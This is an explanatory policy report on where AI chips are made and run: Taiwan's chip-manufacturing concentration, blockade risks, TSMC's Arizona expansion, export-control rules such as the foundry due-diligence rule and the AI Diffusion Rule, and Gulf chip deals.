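# Risks of placing AI chips, data centres and chip factories in geopolitically sensitive regions

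## Where AI chips are made and run, and what it means to control them

Modern artificial intelligence runs on AI chips, specialised processors that perform vast numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. The best-known are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell series, while Google and Amazon design their own, the TPU and Trainium. A chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. Companies install thousands of them, and in the largest cases hundreds of thousands, in data centres, which are buildings that supply the chips with electricity, cooling and network connections. "Compute" means both the chips' processing power and the hardware that provides it.

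A single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Most of the finished chips go to the United States. The rest go to data centres elsewhere, including large new sites in the Persian Gulf and Southeast Asia. For governments that want a say over AI, chips are the obvious thing to control. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) point out that compute is a physical resource, so a state can track and control it in ways it cannot control data. For the same reason, smugglers can carry chips off, armies can bomb them and host governments can seize them.

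### From a design in California to a rack of servers

Nvidia, based in California, designs its chips but owns no factory that could make them. It sends the designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which is a company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC's machines project the circuit pattern onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, one layer at a time. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds machines that can print with it. Japan is a major source of the light-sensitive coatings and blank wafers, according to the supply-chain map in Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026).

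Each wafer yields a batch of logic dies, the parts that calculate. A die sits idle when data reaches it too slowly, so it needs fast memory right beside it. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes this high-bandwidth memory as stacks of memory chips placed next to the die. The main suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. TSMC then joins the die and memory into one package, using a process it calls CoWoS, and does most of this in Taiwan as well. A shortage of dies, memory or packaging capacity can by itself delay the finished chip.

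After packaging, manufacturers mount the package on a circuit board, build the boards into servers and fit the servers into racks, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Taiwan does much of this assembly too, so even a data centre in Texas depends on the island for both chips and servers. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors estimate that a 20 percent American tariff on Taiwan-assembled servers would cost a mid-sized US data centre $172 million over its life if buyers bore 60 percent of the tariff.

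The racks go to the companies that ordered them. These are often hyperscalers, which are very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and sometimes neoclouds, which are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Most of the companies that build the most capable AI models do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. Instead, they rent remote access, which means they use chips over a network without owning or moving them. People who type questions into these companies' products also use the chips remotely.

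### Training, inference and the choice of site

Training produces a model. The chips process huge amounts of text and other data, and adjust billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's outputs are good. Whoever copies the weights has the model. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. It also needs the weights, so a company that serves its model from five countries keeps a copy in each.

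Distance to users hardly matters for training, because a run can take months and nobody is waiting for an immediate response. The chips must be close to one another, however, and they need a lot of power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading system of March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Tennessee, had 200,000 chips and required about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American households. Its successor, Colossus 2, is now the largest AI data centre in the world. Any place that can supply power on that scale is a candidate, though copyright law may make it hard to train leading models in certain countries.

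Cost does little to narrow the choice of where to build. About 80 percent of the capital cost of an AI data centre is computing equipment, which sells for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land or labour changes the total only slightly. The Carnegie model of data-centre economics suggests that how quickly a site can get power matters more than the price of electricity. Fast access to power is a large part of the Gulf's appeal.

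Inference is less mobile, though analysts differ on how much less. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats it as sensitive to latency, the time a request takes to travel to the data centre and the answer to travel back. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think latency is not a significant factor in most current uses of AI, but expect it to matter more as self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation spread. For now, the law is probably a stronger reason to keep inference local, since many countries have privacy and data-sovereignty laws that require some work to be done within their borders. A bank in a country with such a law needs local chips even if the network is fast.

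### How much compute each country has

AI chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them is misleading. Analysts instead measure them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) with the same processing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* compares chips by peak operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a short format that is precise enough for much AI work, and put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. For example, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives their combined power as 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per chip.

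American export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 8,000. If it runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, it also scores 8,000, so the format the seller advertises does not affect the result.

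There is no census of AI chips. The available estimates are based on either lists of known installations or trade. The Carnegie figures for 2025 cover advanced computing clusters (large groups of chips that work together). Epoch AI published the trade-based estimate in October 2026 and summarises it in *Geopolitics of AI*.

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
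| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Advanced AI clusters, 2025 | About 75% | 14% | Under 5% |
| Pilz and colleagues | Performance of known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | About 75% | About 15% | About 5% |
| Epoch AI | Compute delivered since 2022, from customs and domestic production data | 72% | About 10% | Not in the summary |

Lists of AI clusters depend on what owners disclose. Pilz and colleagues used company announcements and similar public sources, and estimate that they captured 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Their data include about half of Meta's machines and none of Apple's. They checked the country shares against other data and consider them sound, but warn that adding a single system can noticeably shift the distribution. The data on China are the weakest. China's share in their data rose to about 40 percent in early 2022 and then fell back, and they cannot tell whether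 that really happened. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

The size of the American lead also depends on the unit. Known American machines have nearly eight times the computing power of known Chinese ones when measured in H100-equivalents (850,000 against 110,000), but less than five times when measured in 16-bit operations per second. The conversion to H100-equivalents rates each chip at the shortest number format it supports. This puts chips without an 8-bit mode at a disadvantage, and China's stock presumably includes more of them.

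Epoch AI's customs method estimates where chips ended up from trade records and adds the chips that China makes for itself. Because it does not depend on anyone announcing a cluster, it covers small installations and secretive owners. Its weakness is undeclared trade, since a smuggled chip leaves no accurate customs entry at its final destination. Still, the two methods have different sources of error but give nearly the same American share, which is decent evidence that the figure is about right. I would put much less weight on any exact number for China.

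In the trade-based estimate, countries other than the United States and China together hold roughly 18 percent of the total. If the same share applied to the world total of January 2026, it would be about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. This includes the data centres of the Gulf and Southeast Asia. Even if the percentage stays constant, the amount is growing, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months.

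### Four kinds of control

These figures describe where chips are, but not who controls them. Control depends on at least four things: who governs the territory, who owns the building and chips, who runs them day to day, and who supplies new chips and software.

The host country is the state where a foreign-owned or foreign-supplied data centre stands. It can tax the operator, send inspectors, demand data under its own laws and, in extreme cases, cut the power or seize the building. These powers are less useful when officials do not know what is inside. In December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of who was buying advanced chips in the country. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysia had to ask Washington for the importers' names.

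Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The share located in the United States is almost the same, but it covers a different set of chips, because the five companies own data centres abroad and other firms own chips in the United States. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found much wider gaps between where companies are headquartered and where production takes place in the AI supply chain as a whole. Swiss companies supply nine of the 137 inputs they list, while only one of the 137 is produced in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four are produced in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that hosting a company's headquarters or its production does not by itself give a government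 control.

The operator runs the data centre from day to day, and may be the owner or a company the owner hires. Its staff hold the administrator passwords, decide which customers get an account, and can shut a customer out within minutes. The operator is also best placed to know who is using the chips, although a customer can hide its identity by renting through a shell company.

Supply is the slowest of the four to take effect. A data centre replaces its chips and servers every three to six years, and the AI models it serves need frequent updates to stay competitive. Anyone who can withhold these therefore gains more control over the site as time passes. The US government can withhold advanced American chips because their sellers may need an export licence, which is government permission to send a controlled item to a given country, buyer or use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS),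 part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the licensing rules.

The four can be divided among different parties, as in a hypothetical data centre in Malaysia. A Japanese investment fund owns the building and the chips, a French neocloud runs the site, and the chips come from Nvidia under a licence from BIS. The main tenant is a Canadian AI developer, whose model weights are stored on its servers.

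Suppose American officials suspect that another tenant is a front for a Chinese company that is barred from buying such chips. They cannot enter the building themselves. They can refuse the licence for the next shipment, but that would not affect the chips already running. The French operator could close the account the same afternoon, if it believed the Americans and its contract allowed it. Malaysian police could seize the servers, but would need the operator's help to identify them. The Japanese fund could dismiss the operator, probably after months of notice and some litigation. The Canadian developer has none of these powers, although it has the most valuable thing in the building.

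This arrangement carries six risks. War or a blockade could interrupt the supply of chips from Taiwan. Buyers can divert legally exported chips to a buyer, country or use that the rules forbid. A company that cannot buy chips may rent remote access to them instead, without the hardware moving. Spies or insiders could steal model weights. An enemy can attack the buildings that house the hardware, as Iran did in March 2026 when its drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. A host or exporting government can use its control of the hardware as political leverage over adversaries or allies.

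## Dependence on chip factories in Taiwan and the theft of chip know-how

TSMC's share of the chip-manufacturing market depends on how broadly the market is defined. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expected the company's share to reach 44 percent in 2026. That figure covers a broad market, including packaging and the output of firms such as Intel that make their own chips. In leading-edge manufacture, meaning the newest and densest processes, the usual estimate is about 90 percent. These processes are named in nanometres, which once measured a feature on the chip but are now little more than labels. The 2-nanometre process is the newest in volume production, while most current AI chips use versions of the 5- and 3-nanometre processes.

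Advanced packaging, the step that joins dies to memory, is also concentrated. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, forecast that global capacity for CoWoS and similar packaging processes would be 1.3 million wafers in 2026, with the similar processes making up 28 percent. If the rest is TSMC's own process, its share is about 72 percent. Nvidia reportedly reserved more than 60 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2025 and 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, leaving other chip designers to compete for the rest. The new plants TSMC is counting on for more capacity are in Chiayi and Tainan, both in Taiwan.

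### Why no rival could take over quickly

A rival to TSMC would need extreme-ultraviolet machines, and ASML sells only about fifty a year, at roughly $200 million each. The rival would also need a lot of money. TSMC has spent nearly $240 billion on capacity in ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, and plans to invest another $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026.

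Trained staff are harder to acquire. A leading-edge process has around a thousand steps, and engineers have to adjust the settings of each step to work with the others. They learn much of this by running the factory, or fab, and seeing what goes wrong.

The tuning raises yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. A simple model gives yield as e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Suppose an experienced fab has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and a newcomer has 0.3. For a phone chip of one square centimetre, the yields are 90 and 74 percent, a difference the newcomer can probably tolerate. For a large AI die of about eight square centimetres, they are 45 and 9 percent. Designers include spare circuits so that a die with a defect can still be sold, but large dies remain the hardest product to move to an inexperienced fab.

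Customers also have to qualify the new foundry. A chip design follows one foundry's rules for the width and spacing of its features, so to move a chip to Samsung, Nvidia's engineers would have to redesign much of it. They would then have to order trial wafers, test them for reliability and repeat the tests on packaged chips. This takes a year or more even when it goes well.

TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors in July 2026 that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and bring it to high volume (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Samsung and Intel would not start from zero, since both already have advanced processes, but they would have little room for customers displaced from TSMC. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC strengthening foundry leadership amid strong AI and packaging demand* found that leading-edge capacity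 was in tight supply across foundries in the third quarter of 2025.

Chip packaging looks easier to rebuild than a leading-edge fab. TSMC raised the capacity of CoWoS, its advanced packaging process, from about 35,000 wafers a month in late 2024 to about 80,000 in late 2025, and no one has expanded a leading-edge fab that quickly. But TSMC already knew the process, and a company without that knowledge might take longer.

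### What a blockade would stop, and when

If China's navy and coast guard stopped ships and aircraft from reaching Taiwan, data centres abroad would keep running on the chips they already had. New deliveries would stop almost at once, because finished chips are light and valuable and mostly leave by air. Server makers elsewhere could keep building from the parts they had, probably for some weeks, until the scarcest part ran out.

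Electricity is the tightest limit inside Taiwan. The island imports nearly all its fuel and generates close to half its power from liquefied natural gas, but it stores only about eleven days' supply of the gas. Coal and oil stocks last longer, and the government could cut off households and other industries to keep the fabs running, but this would be a painful choice because TSMC alone uses roughly a tenth of the island's power. A brief power failure can also ruin many of the wafers in the machines at the time, and each wafer takes three months or more to make.

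TSMC reported 87 days of inventory at the end of June 2026, but much of it is presumably unfinished wafers that would be stuck inside the fabs during a blockade.

A longer halt in Taiwan's chip production would set AI back further. If sales of computing power kept doubling every nine months, the world's total stock would grow about 2.5-fold a year. A one-year halt would then leave the world with about 40 percent of the compute it would have had without the halt. This calculation ignores chips made elsewhere and old chips going out of service. A one-month halt would do far less damage, but a fab that had lost power or specialist chemicals would need months to get back to normal.

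Two widely quoted estimates cover the wider economy. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade of Taiwan would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. It assumed that Taiwan's trade with the world stopped, and left out sanctions, military escalation and knock-on effects. Most of the total, $1.6 trillion a year, was revenue that companies would lose without Taiwanese chips. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a blockade would cost about 5 percent of world output in the first year, and a war about 10 percent, or $10 trillion. Its war scenario assumed that the United States was drawn in, that trade between China and the American side collapsed, and that the supply of Taiwanese chips was lost.

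One of the two blockade figures measures revenue and the other measures output. Revenue counts the same chip several times as it passes from TSMC to a server maker to a cloud company, while output counts only the value that each company adds. Both estimates predate most of the AI build-out. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 66 percent of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and a new estimate would have to include data centres standing half empty. The totals indicate that the loss would be on the scale of a global recession, but different assumptions can easily double or halve them.

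### Gas and helium from the Gulf

A war elsewhere can also disrupt Taiwan's fabs. Before 2026, the island bought between a quarter and a third of its liquefied natural gas from Qatar. Qatar also produced about a third of the world's helium, which it separates from natural gas. Fabs blow helium behind wafers to remove heat during etching, and few other gases work as well. Helium is hard to stockpile because it is shipped as a very cold liquid that slowly boils off, so a container can store it for only a matter of weeks.

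The war with Iran interrupted Qatar's exports of both in March 2026, but TSMC seems to have coped. In July its finance chief, Wendell Huang, called the impact manageable and credited varied sourcing and safety stocks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *TSMC is accelerating Arizona fab buildout to capitalize on AI demand* (2026), which reproduces a CNBC interview. Huang has reason to reassure investors, but TSMC's accounts support what he said. Revenue rose 12 percent from the first quarter to the second, and gross margin also rose. A serious shortage of power or gases in those months would probably have reduced both.

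This is only weak evidence about the effects of a blockade. Taiwan's ports stayed open in 2026, so buyers could replace Qatari cargoes with gas from Australia or the United States if they paid enough, but a blockade would keep out those replacements too.

### Do the factories protect Taiwan?

Many people in Taiwan think the fabs make the island safer, an idea the journalist Craig Addison named the "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. One argument for it is that China's own industry needs Taiwanese chips, so an attack would also damage China. The other is that the United States and its allies need the chips even more, and would therefore help to defend the island. Brookings uses Taiwan as an imperfect analogy for data centres abroad, saying that if training clusters that are slow to rebuild become concentrated in another country, the United States may take on new security commitments to defend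 them.

The argument about China's own losses has weakened. American export rules restrict China's purchases of the best AI chips, and most new compute goes to the United States, so if TSMC's fabs stopped, American AI companies would lose far more than Chinese ones. A Chinese government that believed it was losing an AI race might count this as a benefit. China would still suffer, because its factories put huge numbers of less advanced Taiwanese chips into phones, cars and appliances, and a war would hurt its other trade.

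Critics also doubt that chips matter much to China's decision whether to invade Taiwan. China's leaders claim the island for reasons of history, nationalism and military position, and did so long before TSMC existed. China did not invade in the decades before TSMC led the industry, so the absence of war since then is weak evidence that the shield works.

An invader could not expect to capture working fabs, because the machines need parts, software and engineers from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Bloomberg also reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the most advanced machines remotely. In a 2021 article for the US Army War College's journal, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the fabs itself if China invaded. The threat would remove one reason to invade, but it does nothing against a blockade, and many Taiwanese would find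 it hard to accept as a defence of Taiwan.

American protection is the stronger part of Taiwan's "silicon shield", but it depends on the United States having no alternative to Taiwan's chip factories, and a factory in Arizona provides one.

### Arizona and the terms of the move

TSMC announced in 2020 that it would build in Arizona. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that the first fab there was increasing production and contributing to profits. The company broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4, 2026 (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026).

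| Arizona fab | Stage reached | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| First | Makes 4-nanometre chips | In production |
| Second | Equipment due from the fourth quarter of 2026 | 3-nanometre volume production in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | Under construction | Equipment due in September 2027 |
| Fourth | Site preparation under way by July 2026 | None given |
| Fifth | Groundbreaking in December 2026 | None given |

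EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) lists plans for between six and more than ten advanced fabs, along with packaging plants and a research centre. Reports differ on the budget. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) reports that Wei added $100 billion at the December ceremony, for a possible total of $365 billion. The Phoenix Focal's *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab* (2026) attributes the larger total to President Trump and reports that the company confirmed $265 billion. TSMC and the US government also give $265 billion in their formal statements.

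For the next few years, the timing of TSMC's Arizona production matters more than the amount invested. TSMC began volume production of 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, and Arizona will start almost five years later. When TSMC made its first wafers of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025, the dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Until American packaging plants can handle the volume, a blockade of Taiwan would also cut off the supply of many chips made in Arizona. TSMC is also building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan, so capacity is growing there as well as in Arizona.

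Building abroad costs more. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points in the early years and 3 to 4 later. On the $40.2 billion of revenue it earned in the second quarter of 2026, 3 points come to about $1.2 billion a quarter. TSMC pays this at first, but it has so little competition that it can pass some of the cost on to customers.

The US government has used tariffs to encourage companies to make chips in the United States. In trade terms announced by the United States and Taiwan in January 2026, Taiwanese companies undertook to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government undertook to back another $250 billion in credit. While a company is building chip fabs in the United States, it may import chips free of the special semiconductor tariff, up to 2.5 times the new fabs' planned capacity. The limit falls to 1.5 times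 once the fabs are finished, which gives the company a reason to start another. How much a company saves depends on the size of the tariff. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was planning a broad tariff on semiconductors, with an exemption for companies that commit to American manufacturing.

In late 2025, Taiwanese officials described a limit called N-2, under which fabs abroad may use only processes at least two generations behind the best in Taiwan. Its effect depends on what counts as a generation. Taiwan's major generations have gone from 3 to 2 nanometres, and the next, A14, will arrive in 2028. If only these count, TSMC's Arizona fabs would have to wait until 2028 to produce 3-nanometre chips, a year later than TSMC plans. If officials also count the intermediate versions that TSMC introduces between major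 generations, that plan would comply. A14 is also on the roadmap for Arizona, but if major generations keep arriving about three years apart, a rule that counts only those would delay it until about 2034.

Each advanced process that moves to Arizona reduces the damage a blockade of Taiwan could do to the United States. Taiwan's government has to consider that the United States would then also lose less by abandoning the island. With the N-2 rule, it is trying to satisfy the Americans while keeping them dependent on Taiwan for the newest chips. The rule seems likely to hold for some years, if only because fabs take so long to build, but American officials have an obvious reason to press for exceptions.

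### Theft by staff and suppliers

More sites also mean more people who know the trade secrets. Each site needs the recipe for the process it runs. Engineers sent there, local recruits and technicians from equipment suppliers all work with that process, and any of them may later work for someone else.

A supplier needs some of a chipmaker's know-how to do its job. A company that sells etching machines has to show that its machine works with the customer's materials and settings, and the more it knows about them, the better its offer will be. A case involving TSMC's 2-nanometre process began this way. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, makes machines that coat, etch and clean wafers for TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors arrested six people, including a former Tokyo Electron employee, on suspicion of stealing TSMC's trade secrets.

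Chen Li-ming had been an engineer at TSMC before he moved to Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary to handle equipment sales. The court found that he used his friendships with former colleagues to get TSMC's secrets. He photographed and copied material and passed it on to help Tokyo Electron make better bids for TSMC's business, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). He did this from 2023 to 2025. The judge said his motive was mainly to "improve his personal work performance". On April 27, 2026, the court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison under Taiwan's security law and fined the subsidiary 150 million Taiwan dollars (about $4.7 million), according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Worker at Tokyo Electron Taiwan Unit Guilty of Info Theft* (2026).

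The company that stood to gain from the theft was a trusted supplier from a friendly country, and no Chinese spy appears in this account. The method was ordinary. Limits on which chipmaking processes companies may take abroad would not have prevented the theft, because it all took place in Taiwan. The ten-year prison sentence will presumably deter some engineers, but the theft had gone on for about two years before anyone stopped it.

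Stolen photographs of process settings would help a competitor that already has similar machines and is stuck on particular steps, and could save it time, perhaps a lot. They would not supply extreme-ultraviolet machines, which China cannot buy, or the experience needed for a good yield, so a weak competitor could not match TSMC through theft alone.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese technology company, could design an AI chip but could not get enough good dies made, because American sanctions prevented it from using TSMC. American rules apply to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan because the equipment in them contains American technology.

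In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI chip, and found a die made by TSMC. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. According to TechSpot's summary of a later Reuters report, which cited two unnamed people, Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, and Sophgo passed them to TSMC as an order of its own. TSMC reportedly made nearly 3 million of the dies, according to TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*.

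Sophgo, an affiliate of the cryptocurrency-equipment maker Bitmain, denied ever having had a business relationship with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove this, Taipei Times (2024) reported. The physical evidence shows that TSMC made the die, but the account of how it got to Huawei rests on anonymous sources. Still, an innocent explanation would have to account for the match between Sophgo's order and Huawei's chip.

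TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo after the discovery, but Huawei kept using TSMC dies. A year later, TechInsights found them in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), so Huawei had probably stockpiled them. Each 910C combines two dies, so 3 million dies would be enough for up to 1.5 million chips, before packaging losses.

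Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) reported that the US investigation of TSMC could end in a fine of $1 billion or more. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion fine implies sales of at least $500 million, or around $170 a die. Fines that large are rare. In 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million for shipping hard disk drives worth more than $1.1 billion to Huawei.

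TSMC apparently did not know which company it was ultimately making the chips for. A foundry receives a file of geometric patterns and a customer's description of what the chip is for. It can tell that the die is large and built for heavy calculation, but the file does not identify the company that will sell the product.

### The foundry due-diligence rule

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that made it riskier for foundries not to know what chips they are making. The rule also covers the separate companies that package and test chips (BIS, 2025). Before then, a lot depended on how the seller described a chip, because some chips were exempt from the worldwide licence requirement if they weren't designed or marketed for data centres. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the government now presumes that any advanced logic chip a foundry or packaging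 company exports is a controlled data-centre chip. The presumption covers chips made with processes of 16 or 14 nanometres and below, including many that have nothing to do with AI.

The company then needs a licence unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

- **The designer:** BIS has approved the company that designed the chip, or the designer counts as authorised while its application is pending.
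- **The foundry's own check:** The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that it has fewer transistors than the limit, normally 30 billion.
- **An approved packager:** A packaging company on a US government list confirms the transistor count.

The transistor limit is a sensible test because a powerful AI chip needs many transistors, however it is described in the paperwork. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. The count has to cover the finished package. Otherwise, a designer could stay under the limit by splitting a large chip into several small dies and joining them later.

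Approving a designer takes more judgement. According to the law firm WSGR, a committee of US officials considers the company's record on export controls, its ability to prevent misuse of computing resources and its relationships with other companies. In April 2026 BIS extended the deadline for designers to apply to December 31, 2026. After that date, an applicant can count as authorised for only 180 days.

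The November 2026 rule, which also restricts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, closed two of the three ways a foundry could clear chips for designers from certain countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the change depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. The countries covered are those that already faced tight controls, including China and Russia, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A foundry can no longer clear these designers' chips by counting transistors, even for a small chip. Either the designer must be approved or authorised, or the foundry must get a licence.

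The South Korean news report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the scheme that the change is meant to stop, in which Chinese investors set up a front company in Southeast Asia, keep each chip below the transistor limit and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make it. The rule also burdens honest firms. Small designers without American approval had relied most on the transistor count. Six of the 24 approved packagers, including Samsung, are South Korean, and they may now lose orders from Southeast Asian customers who have no connection with China. The rule took effect on November 19, giving these customers six weeks to apply.

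Sophgo would have a much harder time getting chips from TSMC today, because a Chinese designer needs the American government's approval before TSMC can ship it even a modest advanced chip without a licence. A front company in a country outside the list that hid its Chinese ownership well could still rely on the transistor count, and the foundry would have to discover the real owner. That makes enforcement important. In August 2026 a member of the House called on the government to enforce the 2025 rule so that chipmakers would check their customers properly, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

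## How the United States licenses chips for partners, and its agreements with Gulf states

The US export rules that apply to TSMC's fabs also cover finished chips and servers made with certain American technology, wherever they are. A Taiwanese company that sells Nvidia servers to a buyer in Abu Dhabi may need permission from the US government, even if the servers never pass through the United States.

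### How an export licence works

A server maker in Taiwan that wants to ship racks of Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, to a data centre in Riyadh must first classify the item. A data-centre chip falls into the strictest category, 3A090.a, if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also qualifies if its performance per square millimetre is high enough. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold. Servers that contain such chips face matching controls.

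The next step is to look up which of BIS's lettered country groups the destination is in. Group A contains close partners in export control. Group D contains countries that raise concerns about national security (D:1), chemical and biological weapons (D:3) or missile technology (D:4), or that are under arms embargoes (D:5). Saudi Arabia is in D:4, so the racks need a licence.

The requirement also applies to buyers anywhere in the world if they or their ultimate parent have their headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, such as China. It therefore covers the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company. BIS introduced this test in November 2023, and guidance from May 2026 confirmed it was still in force, according to a legal note on Mondaq.

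The server maker then files an application that names the goods, the quantity, the company that will receive them and the end user. BIS passes it to the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which may object. If the departments disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials, and an appeal can go as high as the president.

Officials review licence applications under a policy of presumed approval, presumed refusal or case-by-case review. Changing this policy can matter as much as changing the licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for example, moved chips such as Nvidia's H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review for buyers in China.

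An approved licence usually has conditions, which may limit the number of chips, name the building where they must stay, bar certain people from using them and require regular reports. BIS can investigate the buyer before approval and send an export control officer to inspect the hardware afterwards, but it has had only about a dozen of these officers worldwide. An inspector can count the servers to confirm that nobody has resold them, but the count doesn't show who is using them.

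### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world but exempted some buyers. It divided countries into three tiers. The first was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could buy chips almost freely. The third was China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, for which BIS would refuse licences by default. Well over a hundred countries were in the second tier, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, but also Poland, Switzerland and Israel.

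Each middle-tier country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. A government could double the cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year, did not count towards the cap.

Large data-centre companies could avoid the country cap if they met security standards and BIS approved them as verified end users. An approved company from the first tier had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI compute in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with 1 million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 of them in the UAE. BIS could also approve companies from the middle tier, under a separate limit that rose to about 320,000 H100s per country by the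 end of 2027.

The rule also introduced the first American export control on model weights. It covered unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold that few if any models had reached at the time. A developer would need a licence to store such weights on a server abroad unless an exception applied, and the exceptions mainly favoured companies from the first tier.

Biden's officials wanted to keep most of the world's AI compute in the United States and allied countries, and to make security a condition of large purchases elsewhere. Nvidia warned that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. Several governments resented being placed in the middle tier, and the European Union objected that the rule treated some of its members worse than others.

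On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, the worldwide requirement remained in the regulations, but BIS enforced it only for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for companies from D:5 countries or Macau, as it explained in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Morrison Foerster describes a long period of uncertainty about which parts of the old rule were still valid.

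BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, including the control on model weights. The same measure, which also restricts remote access by Chinese companies, restored the earlier licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying American companies can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments. This exemption depends mainly on where a company has its headquarters, whereas the Diffusion Rule made an American company's access depend on how much of its compute stayed in the United States.

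### G42 and its break with China

With the caps gone, the Gulf states had to negotiate directly with Washington for access to chips. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI and cloud computing company, was both the UAE's main asset and its main liability in those negotiations. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company.
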